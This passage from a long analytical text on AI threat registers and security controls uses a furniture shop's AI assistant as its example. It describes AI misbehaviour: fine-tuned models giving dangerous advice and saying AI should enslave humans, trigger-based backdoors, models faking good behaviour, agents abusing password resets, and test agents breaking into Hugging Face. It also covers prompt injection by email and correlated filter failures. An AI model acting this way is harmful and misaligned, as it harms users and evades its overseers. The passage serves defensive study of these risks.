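In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for what baselines miss by auditing three American standards, which protect federal tax records, card payments and the electric grid. They read each standard literally, as a checklist, which compliance experts confirmed was common practice. They found 148 issues, of varying severity, that could arise even in an organisation that complied perfectly. Experts from organisations that use the standards examined 49 of these issues. They confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

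This is strong evidence that a fully compliant organisation can be insecure. It is much weaker evidence on whether the organisation would have done better by deriving its own controls, because the researchers had no organisations that did so to compare it with. They also audited the standards with expertise that many users of baselines lack.

The study did expose a weakness specific to common lists. There was no clear procedure for reporting a security problem in a standard, and the researchers had mixed success in getting the problems fixed. A shop owner can correct a mistake in the shop's own register in an afternoon, but a mistake in a payment standard affects everyone who follows it until a committee revises the text.

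Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) similarly audited three pieces of AI guidance in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns. By their measures, the NIST framework failed to address 69.23% of the risks they identified, and the UK toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

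These percentages deserve less weight than the American findings. The auditors decided what counted as a concern and how serious it was, so two decimal places overstate the precision of the results. All three documents are also broad guidance and were never meant as complete sets of security controls. The audit is a fair warning to a company that thinks adopting such a framework makes its AI system secure, but it doesn't test a detailed baseline.

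### Starting with functions

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O’Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares three ways that companies building the most capable AI models could choose their controls.

| Approach | Starting point | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Kinds of activity every developer needs, such as governance and protection against insiders | Gives some resilience against unknown threats as well as known ones, even as technology changes | Hard to set priorities or see which threats it covers |
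| Lifecycle | The stages of developing and running a system | Brings safety in early, at the design stage | Can omit activities that belong to no single stage |
| Threat-based | The methods of attackers | Prepares defences against particular methods | Covers only adversaries |

The functional approach is the closest to a baseline, since it begins with what an organisation should do and leaves the threats for later. Ee and colleagues advise developers to start with it because, in October 2023, it had the most detailed material, especially NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the guidance that others had built on it. They don't claim that it protects better than the other two approaches. They call all three complementary and want developers and government agencies to build up the other two.

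Applying the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 revealed gaps. Among other things, the commitments lacked a pre-deployment review tied to the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after deployment. Checking against a list of customary functions is a good way to find such omissions, because nobody has to imagine a particular disaster first.

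The practical reason has since weakened, because developers now have detailed material for starting from either threats or functions. GovTech's register provides a threat-based starting point that isn't limited to adversaries. NIST (2025) added to the functional material in December 2025 with a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

Ee and colleagues also noted that AI had nothing like NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of about 1,000 security controls that US federal agencies select from. Several organisations have since tried to fill that gap, mostly by combining a common list with an analysis of threats.

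### SAFE-AI and the NIST overlays

MITRE, the American non-profit behind ATT&CK, selects controls from the existing catalogue by threat. Its *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. A large table matches threats to these elements. Each cell lists the NIST controls that matter most for that threat in that element, and each row ends with the residual risk. *SAFE-AI* marks 100 controls as potentially affected by AI and supplies questions an assessor can ask the system's owner.

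One row covers the loss of a model, where an attacker destroys or corrupts it. Its controls include AC-06, "least privilege", which gives each person and program only the access they need. The row also describes the residual risk more openly than most baselines do. Limits on access don't stop insiders who already have it, and someone could tamper with the model unnoticed.

The table is less reliable in the next row, which covers attackers who "poison" a model by changing its code, parameters or training data. The description recommends restricting access, testing continually and recording normal performance so that changes stand out, but the only control listed is SR-03, which concerns the supply chain. A team that looked up only the control numbers would miss most of the advice, much as a user of GovTech's register could miss the circuit breaker.

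SAFE-AI has the advantage that federal assessors already know the catalogue and can keep their usual procedure. But like CRAMM, it can't recommend a control that isn't in its catalogue. SAFE-AI also leaves out fairness and reliability, which Kressel and colleagues consider separate from security.

NIST is working on its own version, a series of *overlays*, which are selections of catalogue controls adapted to a particular use. In its outline for the first overlay, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. NIST then matches known attacks on AI with controls, notes which controls the baseline already includes, and adapts them to the use in question. Each entry is to state whether the control is in the baseline and which attack it answers, so NIST in effect supplies the trace link in advance.

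The first overlay concerns *predictive AI*, which forecasts outcomes from data. One of its two examples is software that screens job applicants. The overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they do not cover the harm done when secure software rejects good candidates for bad reasons, just as ISO 27001 does not cover the shop's unauthorised refund.

Work on the overlays has been slow. In 2025 NIST hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. The January outline moved this to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, with final versions of all the volumes in 2027. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because a presidential order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". At the beginning of December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control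 Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had no public draft, and its newest listed document was the January outline. The overlay for AI agents is last in the planned order, although agents such as the shop's assistant are already in use.

### A long list and a short one

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, was quicker, publishing its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix extends the association's older list for cloud services and contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It labels each objective with the categories of threat it addresses, such as data poisoning or model theft, and with who is responsible for it, since a company that rents a model can't do the work of the company that trained it. The shop could use the responsibility labels to set aside everything that belongs to its supplier. But the threat categories are too broad to serve as a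 threat register. A team that starts from "data poisoning" still has to describe how someone could poison its data.

The Unified Control Framework instead tries to keep the list short. A company that must satisfy five regulators would rather write one procedure for human oversight than five. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), of the AI governance company Credo AI, start from a catalogue of risks and a set of legal requirements and arrive at 42 controls, each of which can address several risks and laws at once. They checked the result by mapping it to Colorado's AI Act.

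Controls as general as "human oversight" can easily fail the replacement test. A company can still use the 42 controls as headings and write under each one how it addresses a particular threat in a particular system. The mapping to Colorado's law is useful to a compliance department because it shows that the controls correspond to legal duties, but it doesn't show that they reduce harm. The same is true of the 243 objectives in the longer list.

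### Who knows the threats

All four of these mixed forms split the analysis between the people who write a list of controls and the system's owner. People who prefer baselines and people who prefer derivation disagree mainly about who is better placed to know the threats.

People who write a common list of controls know what has happened to thousands of organisations, so they can tell common attacks from rare ones. The owner of a single system can't do that, but knows what the system can reach, what would hurt the business and what changed last week. The list writers' knowledge counts for more when systems are much alike and attackers reuse their methods, and the results for Cyber Essentials fit this. The owner's knowledge becomes more important as a system's powers become more unusual.

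Many AI agents run on the same few language models, so a trick that works on one may well work on thousands, and whoever publishes a list can warn everybody at once. But the consequences depend on what each owner has allowed the agent to do. The furniture shop can learn from a list that strangers hide instructions in email, but not that last year's invoices are in the same mailbox or that a customer shares a name with somebody across town.

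For many threats, then, the shop can learn from a common list how the harm starts, and work out for itself how far the harm could spread. Tracing the spread takes little security expertise. The manager only has to go through what the assistant can open, send and promise, which she knows better than any committee that writes such lists. The list does have to be reasonably up to date, and an owner who waited for NIST's overlay on agents would have had no list to start from in 2026.

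## Threats that are not on the list

Even a current list from a well-informed committee leaves out some threats, and so does the shop's own register. These gaps especially matter in risk-first design, because people who derive every control from the register have no reason to build a control for a threat it omits.

A threat can be missing for four reasons.

| Why it is missing | Example | Remedy |
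|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew of it | Before 2025, nobody had shown that training a language model on flawed code could make it give cruel advice | Testing that doesn't start from a list |
| Other people knew of it, but the authors did not | The shop's assistant goes on answering mail after the manager leaves | Other people's lists and incident reports |
| The authors thought of it and left it out | The shop decides that its supplier is unlikely to go bankrupt and delete the mailbox | A record of rejected threats, which somebody rereads |
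| The authors listed it in the wrong form | The shop lists hidden instructions "from strangers", but one comes from a regular customer whose mailbox a thief has taken over | Varying the details of each entry |

The wrong remedy wastes effort. If the shop hires a consultant who rediscovers the supplier's bankruptcy, the manager will probably reject it again for the same reason. Reading more lists won't reveal a threat that nobody has written down.

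After an accident, it can be hard to tell why people left a threat off the list, because they have an obvious motive to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Dated records help settle the question. If someone had already published the threat, it was known, and if it appears in their own notes, they rejected it.

### Threats that other people had already listed

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, measured how many threats people overlook when using STRIDE, the checklist of six kinds of attack. The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue that divided the six kinds of attack into concrete threats. Two of the researchers identified the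 threats in the catalogue that applied to the system, about 60 for most teams, and counted how many of these each team had reported.

The average team found 21.1 threats, overlooked 38.7 and reported 4.9 that were wrong. On average, teams found 36% of the threats that applied. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with some security controls and found 31%. Results varied widely between teams, with one overlooking 2 threats and another 52.

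These student teams missed threats even though they had the catalogue in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two categories with the most misses and found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. The researchers had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. Teams that spent longer on the task did not find more threats, and the students had little idea of how much they had missed.

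The study covered only one system, and professionals might do better than students. But the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most, according to a report the study cites. The result also overstates how well the teams did, because the researchers counted misses only against STRIDE's own catalogue, so they could not count a threat outside it, such as an unauthorised refund with no attacker.

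A team could reduce such misses by going through the catalogue line by line and marking whether each threat applies, but this takes time. The students needed an average of 33 minutes of work to identify each correct threat, so at that rate one person would need about 33 hours to find all 60.

Published lists of AI risks have large gaps too. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects such lists in a database at MIT. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 categories. The average document covers 8 categories, and the range is from 1 to 20. Only 7% of the documents (about five) mention risks from interactions between AI systems, and only two mention the welfare of AI systems.

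A document that covers eight categories may still suit its purpose, since a list for software engineers has little use for an entry on the quality of employment. The sorting may also contain mistakes, because Slattery and colleagues did not extract and code the risks in duplicate and have not tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way. Still, such mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap between 8 and 24. An organisation that treats a single published list as complete will almost certainly miss a risk that another list includes.

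Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 categories as a checklist in design reviews. Most of them add nothing for the furniture shop, but "overreliance and unsafe use" reveals a threat the manager hadn't considered. After six months of good replies, she may stop checking the delivery dates the assistant gives to customers.

However, the database can include only threats identified in at least one of the 74 documents. It therefore helps an organisation learn about threats already known to others, but won't reveal any that nobody has identified yet.

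### Threats left out on purpose

No organisation can act on 1,725 risks, so each has to leave some out. ARC's filters, for example, drop threats with low scores or no supporting evidence. This becomes a problem when nobody records the decision, or when everyone assumes that an omitted threat is on somebody else's list.

The National Risk Register is the external version of the British government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country (UK government, *National Risk Register 2026*, 2026). In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a minister at the Cabinet Office, replied that the 2025 register refers to the challenges of AI as a *chronic* risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

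The government's classification of AI as a chronic risk is defensible for most of AI's effects, which build up over years. But a loss of control could happen within hours, and emergency planners would look for it among the emergencies. The government could keep its classification and add a short entry there that refers planners to the analysis of chronic risks.

The shop could do something similar on a smaller scale by recording, for each threat it rejects, the date, the reason, and an event that would reopen the question. For the threat of the supplier's bankruptcy, the manager might write "unlikely; look again if the supplier stops answering support requests". Without the reopening event, she would have to remember the threat herself while she was busy dealing with the supplier.

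### The UK's plans for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had long planned for an influenza pandemic, but their preparations were inadequate for the one that came. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the Inquiry criticised them for planning only for influenza and not considering other pathogens, such as coronaviruses.

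The government's risk assessments did have an entry for diseases other than influenza. According to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, the entry was modelled on SARS, a coronavirus that had spread in 2003, and put the toll at no more than around 200 deaths in the UK. The Inquiry called this a "significant error" because planners would take it to mean that such a disease could not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Covid killed an estimated 230,000 people in Britain (The National, 2024), more than a thousand times the figure in the assessments.

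A threat listed in the wrong form can do more harm than one left off the list. A planner who wondered about a new coronavirus would have found the SARS entry and had good reason to stop worrying. The entry also appeared to have a control, because assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly mentioned contingency plans for a SARS-like outbreak. The Herald reports that the government could not produce any evidence of these plans. Baroness Hallett, who chaired the Inquiry, was not satisfied that they had ever existed.

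Influenza was a sensible priority, and the Inquiry had the benefit of knowing which pandemic came. Judging the SARS entry takes less hindsight, because nobody in 2019 had grounds to assume that the next new disease would spread as poorly as SARS had. The National reports that the Inquiry considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

Planners had listed an influenza that spreads easily and a different disease that spreads poorly. Changing one detail would have given them the missing scenario, a disease other than influenza that spreads easily. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* reports that the national register now includes variations of its worst-case scenarios as a result of a review the government commissioned from the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2021. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* also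 recommends assessing a wider range of risks.

Planners can also use variations for physical dangers whose size they have to guess, such as the tsunami that flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant, and for threats involving AI agents. In the shop's entry, a stranger sends a message with a hidden instruction. If the manager varies the sender, the instruction may come from a customer's stolen mailbox. If she varies the format, it may be inside a photograph, and if she varies the timing, the assistant may read it weeks later while looking up an old order. She can't build a separate control for every variation, but she can check whether her existing controls would still work. For example, a filter that scans only plain text would miss the instruction in the photograph.

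### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, a researcher at the non-profit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported a threat that had apparently been unknown. They called it *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes how they trained GPT-4o and an open model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user was not warned about. When asked harmless questions unrelated to code, the retrained GPT-4o told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

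The model trained on insecure code gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this behaviour. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, the resulting model did not show it.

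Betley called the discovery "totally accidental". Before publishing, his team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder reports that the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Asking before publication was sensible, because people who already know a result often believe they expected it.

But the survey measured surprise, and a surprising threat can still be easy to describe. Its respondents had no trouble understanding a description of the result. If somebody had proposed the threat for a register in 2024, colleagues would probably have scored it as very unlikely and dropped it. People also already knew of loosely similar failures, such as the "Waluigi effect", in which a model meant to play a helpful character switches to its opposite. A team could therefore have written a broader entry, such as "further training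 changes how the model behaves on unrelated subjects", and tested for it by asking the model a wide range of questions after each round of training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) have since argued, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that the effect can be predicted. Before the harmful training, they measured how far a model's internal representation of a question lay from the centre of the training examples. The closer the question was, the more malicious the answer after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of models and data. That figure is for questions averaged in groups of up to 20, in whichever layer of the model gave the best result, so a prediction about a single question would be less accurate.

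Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the bad effects of training before anyone trains the model. Their forecaster uses a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. It combines these ratings with how often each kind of failure usually appears and how the model behaved before training. Given one case where a failure appeared and one where it didn't, the forecaster gave the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and between 48% and 65% for leading language models that were simply asked the question. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation.

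Both results show that people can predict this threat now that they know about it, but not that anyone could have listed it earlier. Chen and colleagues have to specify which failure their forecaster should look for, from a list of 16, so it can't warn anyone about a failure that isn't on the list.

It still isn't clear how the entry should read. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples at first seemed to cure the model, but this was largely due to differences in the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen sets of training data, with one training run for each combination. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could misbehave in markedly different ways, so an entry that says only "the model becomes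 misaligned" is too coarse. The furniture shop would want to know whether its assistant is likely to flatter customers, lie to them or give them dangerous advice, because it would need different controls for each.

### The argument from incompleteness

Critics of risk-first design can turn these gaps into a general argument:

1. A register includes only threats that its authors can describe.
2. Some harms come about in ways that nobody can describe beforehand.
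3. Under a strict rule, an organisation builds no control without an entry in the register.
4. Therefore some harms will meet no control.

Nobody will have designed a control for a threat that is not on the list, but a control built for a listed threat may still stop it. Suppose a shop requires a manager to approve refunds because its AI assistant once promised one by mistake. The same requirement would stop a refund prompted by a hidden instruction, or one attempted by a model that bad training had made malicious.

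A filter that looks for planted instructions works against only one cause of harm. A limit on what the assistant can open, send or promise works whatever the cause, so it's more likely to help against a threat that nobody has thought of. Organisations can't simply rely on this protection, as Britain's influenza plans showed, but they can measure it by counting how many newly discovered threats their existing controls would have stopped. If a company discovered eight new threats last year, its gaps are less worrying if those controls would have stopped seven than if they would have stopped one.

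A register includes only threats that someone can describe, but the description can be broad. "The assistant sends a customer's details to the wrong person, for whatever reason" covers causes that nobody has identified yet, and a designer can still see which step to block. "Something unexpected happens" is too vague for that. A broad title also isn't enough if the details are narrow. The British entry for diseases other than influenza sounded broad, but its details described a disease like SARS.

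It is hard to prove that some harms can't be described beforehand, since anyone who gives an example has just described one. Past surprises are better evidence, but emergent misalignment shows only that nobody described the threat in that form beforehand. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that there are always more threats than people have time to write down. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that it is impossible to anticipate every way to make a large model misbehave, because its creator has seen only a fraction of its possible uses.

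The weaker claim, that lists omit threats people could have thought of, is enough for the argument. The shop loses just as much money to a threat the manager had no time to think of as to one nobody could imagine. In the STRIDE study, the teams missed almost two thirds of the threats in a printed catalogue. But the weaker claim is also a less serious objection to risk-first design, because people can make better lists.

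Few organisations follow the strict rule about entries and controls. GovTech comes closest, by requiring every control to map to an entry. The ISO standards allow controls from a customary list. Even under the strict rule, an organisation could enter "our register is incomplete" as a threat. That entry would justify only measures that work without knowledge of the cause, such as a quick way to switch the system off. The organisation can test these measures. The shop's owner, for example, could time how long it takes her to stop the assistant on a Sunday.

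The argument therefore succeeds against an organisation that defines threats narrowly, strictly requires each safeguard to trace to a listed threat, and never updates its register. Other organisations still need to know roughly how much their registers leave out.

### Estimating the gap with two teams

A simple way to estimate how many threats are missing from a list is to have two teams analyse the same system independently, then count the threats that both found. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

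Suppose that team A lists 30 threats, team B lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. Team A found 18 of team B's 24 threats, or 75%. If team A also found 75% of all the threats that exist, its 30 threats are 75% of the total, so the total is 40. In general:

Estimated total = threats listed by A × threats listed by B ÷ threats listed by both

which here is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the teams have listed 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different threats, so an estimated four are missing.

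The estimate is right only if the threats one team found are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. In practice, some threats are easier to find than others, and two teams that have read the same books tend to overlook the same ones. Suppose the system also has 20 threats that involve no attacker, and both teams learned to look only for attacks. Neither team lists any of the 20, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60 and the teams have missed 24 threats.

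Across all 60 threats, team A finds half and team B finds 40%. If their successes were unrelated, both teams would find 50% × 40% = 20% of the threats, which is 12. They share 18, because both succeed on the same easy threats. The overlap is 1.5 times the expected size, and the formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate is two thirds of the true total. Shared blind spots always push the estimate down, so it is safest to treat "four missing" as a minimum.

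The STRIDE study gives mixed evidence on how serious this problem is. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams kept missing, which suggests that many of their misses were scattered. If the misses were independent, two teams that each found 36% of the threats would together find 59%, and three would find 74%. But the teams were students who had taken the same course and used the same catalogue, so they would all have missed any threat outside it, and the researchers would not have noticed.

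An organisation can make blind spots less alike by choosing people with different expertise. The shop could ask the manager for one list and a security consultant for the other. But if the two specialise too much, with the manager listing only mistakes and the consultant only attacks, the lists would barely overlap and the estimate would instead be far too high.

The estimate also depends on someone's judgment of when two entries describe the same threat. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data or government surveillance, and that people also use different names for the same risk. If a strict judge accepts only 12 of the 18 matches in the example, the estimated total rises from 40 to 60. Chance also matters with such small numbers. Sixteen matches would give a total of 45 with seven missing, and 20 would give 36 with two missing. The method can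 therefore show only roughly whether a register is nearly complete or barely started.

### Testing, incident reports and revision

Of the usual remedies, only open-ended testing, in which people try out a system without a list of threats to check, can reveal a threat nobody knew of. Betley's team found emergent misalignment this way. According to Quanta Magazine, the retrained model gave itself a low score when the team asked it to rate its own alignment, but it refused a request for a napalm recipe. It gave alarming answers only when the researchers moved on to innocent questions, such as what to do when bored. A tester with a list of dangerous requests might well have stopped after the refusal and passed the model.

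Rare failures take many attempts to find. If a model misbehaves on one question in a thousand, a tester needs to ask about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. In another of the team's experiments, which The Decoder describes, a model misbehaved only when the user's text contained a particular trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions and still see nothing wrong.

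Developers can also misuse what testers find. Chen and colleagues warn that retraining a model for safety after each failure can fit it too closely to the tests, and may even teach it to hide its misbehaviour. It helps to reserve some test questions for a final check and never show them to the developers.

Incident reports are the easiest way to learn what other people know, but they are much less useful for threats that have not yet caused harm anywhere, and they help only when somebody acts on them. Defence Online (2026) reports that the British government added seven risks to its national register in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new scenarios include a mass computer outage like the one the security firm CrowdStrike caused two years earlier. A company that runs AI agents can't wait that long, because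 it may have replaced its agents twice by then.

The shop can collect small incidents of its own. The manager should record the assistant's odd but harmless replies to customers, not just the cases in which the shop lost money, because the fault behind a harmless reply might do damage in another message.

Scheduled revision gives people a reason to look again at threats they rejected or described badly. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) promises updates "at appropriate intervals", which sets no deadline. According to The National, the Covid-19 Inquiry asked for a new pandemic strategy and a nationwide exercise to test it at least every three years. A fixed deadline is better because everyone can see when the government misses it.

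Yet a schedule doesn't guarantee that anyone will rethink the list. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) compares worst-case scenarios from national assessments in 2014, 2016 and 2019, and after all three the country was still preparing for influenza. People who begin a revision by reading the old document can easily adopt its assumptions. The shop could avoid this by asking a new employee to list what might go wrong with the assistant before she sees the register. This would give the manager some fresh ideas and a second list for the two-team estimate. The manager would have to ask soon, because after a few weeks the new employee would overlook the same threats as everyone else.

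## Threats that arise between systems and between controls

An entry in a threat register usually describes one thing going wrong. An *interaction threat* exists only when two or more systems, capabilities or controls act together, so a team can examine each one separately and still miss the threat.

Suppose the furniture shop gives its assistant a web browser to track deliveries. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, which takes a browser to request and access to the mail to receive. An assistant with both could get into almost any account registered to the manager's address, such as the shop's account with its timber supplier. The register might have sensible entries for mail and for browsing and still omit this threat.

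### Counting the combinations

The ARC register that Khoo and colleagues describe has 46 entries. The number of pairs is

46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035

and the number of groups of three is 46 × 45 × 44 ÷ 6 = 15,180. At ten minutes each, the pairs would keep one person busy for more than four working weeks, and the triples for more than a year. Doubling the length of the register would roughly quadruple the number of pairs.

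All that work could still miss the password problem, because neither reading mail nor browsing the web is a threat. Pairing capabilities makes more sense. ARC's 13 capabilities give 78 pairs, which would take 13 hours at the same pace, and few agents have all 13. Vibe Coder, the invented coding agent, has seven capabilities and therefore 21 pairs, which would take an afternoon.

A team can skip a pair if nothing that one capability produces can ever reach the other. It has to look for indirect routes too, such as a folder that one part of the system writes to and another part reads. (System-theoretic analysis, which starts from losses, looks for such routes more methodically.)

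Interactions also arise outside a single system's capabilities. The table gives an example of each type from the shop and a question that might help someone find it.

| Where the interaction arises | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in one system | The assistant resets passwords because it can both browse and read mail | What can these two do together that neither can do alone? |
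| Controls with a shared weakness | Two filters run on the same language model and misread the same message | What single event would defeat both? |
| A control that creates a hazard | The evening list of sent mail puts every customer's name in one place | What harm could follow if this control works exactly as designed? |
| Systems with different owners | A supplier's ordering agent treats the assistant's question about a table as an order | Whose system acts on what ours sends? |

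### Two controls with a shared weakness

Suppose the shop has one filter that scans incoming mail for planted instructions and another that checks what the assistant is about to send, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both.

Now suppose that both filters run on the same language model, and that 5% of attacks use wording this model can't recognise. Those attacks get past both filters. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so among the remaining 95% of attacks it must miss about 5.3% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The share that gets past both is

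5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% ≈ 5.3%

This is more than five times the figure for independent filters, although each filter would get the same result as before if tested alone.

A third filter on the same model would hardly help. If it also missed 10% of attacks, about 5.0% would still get past all three. Adding a cruder control that fails for unrelated reasons instead, such as a rule against sending attachments to new addresses, would cut the share that gets through to about 1.1%, even if that control missed 20% of attacks.

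The shop can check for a shared weakness by running the same 1,000 attacks against both filters. Independent filters would both miss about 10 of them, whereas the filters in this example would both miss about 53. Reading those 53 messages might reveal what they have in common. But if the test didn't include the difficult wording, the filters would look independent. An attacker who discovers that wording will use it every time, and both filters will almost always miss it.

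A table of trace links doesn't show whether two controls in the same row would fail together. A designer could record what each control depends on, such as a model, a supplier, a password or a person's attention, and look for anything that appears twice in the same row.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

AI companies often protect their models with several layers of safeguards, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether this hope is justified for *alignment techniques*, methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

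Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model gives the ratings, following written principles;
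- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

In their analysis, these three share five of the seven failure modes. All three may fail if capabilities jump suddenly, if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, or if the model generalises dangerously from its training. None of them prevents the emergent misalignment that Betley's team found. A company that used all three would have far less protection than three independent layers would give.

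Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers find and change the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the two techniques share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, so for now the pair is mainly a reason for further research.

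Dung and Mai base their comparison on argument, without experiments, and call it highly exploratory. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, the text describes iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, as vulnerable to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither. More importantly, a shared failure mode doesn't show how often two techniques fail together, since both might be vulnerable to a deceptive model and still catch different deceptions. So the table can't supply the 5% in the shop's calculation, but it does show where to look for it.

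The analysis also leaves out safeguards that work from outside the model, such as monitoring and access limits. These may well fail for different reasons than training methods do, which is an argument for including some of them in any set of controls.

### Germanwings flight 9525

After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that an intruder could not force open. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used such a door to lock out the captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

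The *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), from the French air accident investigator BEA, gives the sequence of events. The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. At 9:34:31, someone outside used the buzzer to request access. Knocking on the door began a minute later and lasted three and a half minutes.

The designers of the lock had allowed for an emergency in the cockpit. According to BEA's *Final Report on the Safety Investigation*, quoted in Code7700's *Case Study Germanwings 4U9525*, someone outside can enter an emergency code, which sounds a signal in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds. But anyone inside can refuse entry during those 15 seconds by moving a switch, presumably because a hijacker might have forced a crew member to reveal the code.

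Each feature of the cockpit door addresses a plausible threat. The armour stops an intruder, the code lets the crew in if the pilots collapse, and the switch keeps out an intruder who knows the code. Together they give whoever is inside complete control of the door, which is safe only if that person can be trusted.

A second safeguard may have contributed in a similar way. Medical examiners can ground a pilot who is unfit to fly, but this protects passengers only if the examiners know about the illness. Stricter consequences for reporting an illness give pilots more reason to hide it. The summary of causes in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives includes the co-pilot's probable fear of losing his career if he reported his worsening health, and the lack of insurance against the resulting loss of income.

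BEA acknowledged that the secure door had contributed to the accident but recommended no change to it. According to FlightGlobal, BEA judged attacks from outside the cockpit to be the greater threat. It was right to compare the two threats, because a control can create a hazard and still prevent more harm than it causes. But an airline can keep the door without accepting the new hazard. It could, for instance, require a second crew member to stay in the cockpit whenever a pilot leaves. People would then pass through the door more often, so the airline would have to compare the two risks again.

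Designers can look for such hazards by asking, for each control, what could go wrong if it works perfectly. Fifty controls require only 50 questions, while checking every pair would require 1,225 comparisons. The shop's evening list would pass most tests of whether it works, but by asking this question, designers would see that a thief who gets into the manager's mailbox will find a complete index of her customers. The shop could delete the list automatically after a week.

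### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the tests without the safeguards on its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in these tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

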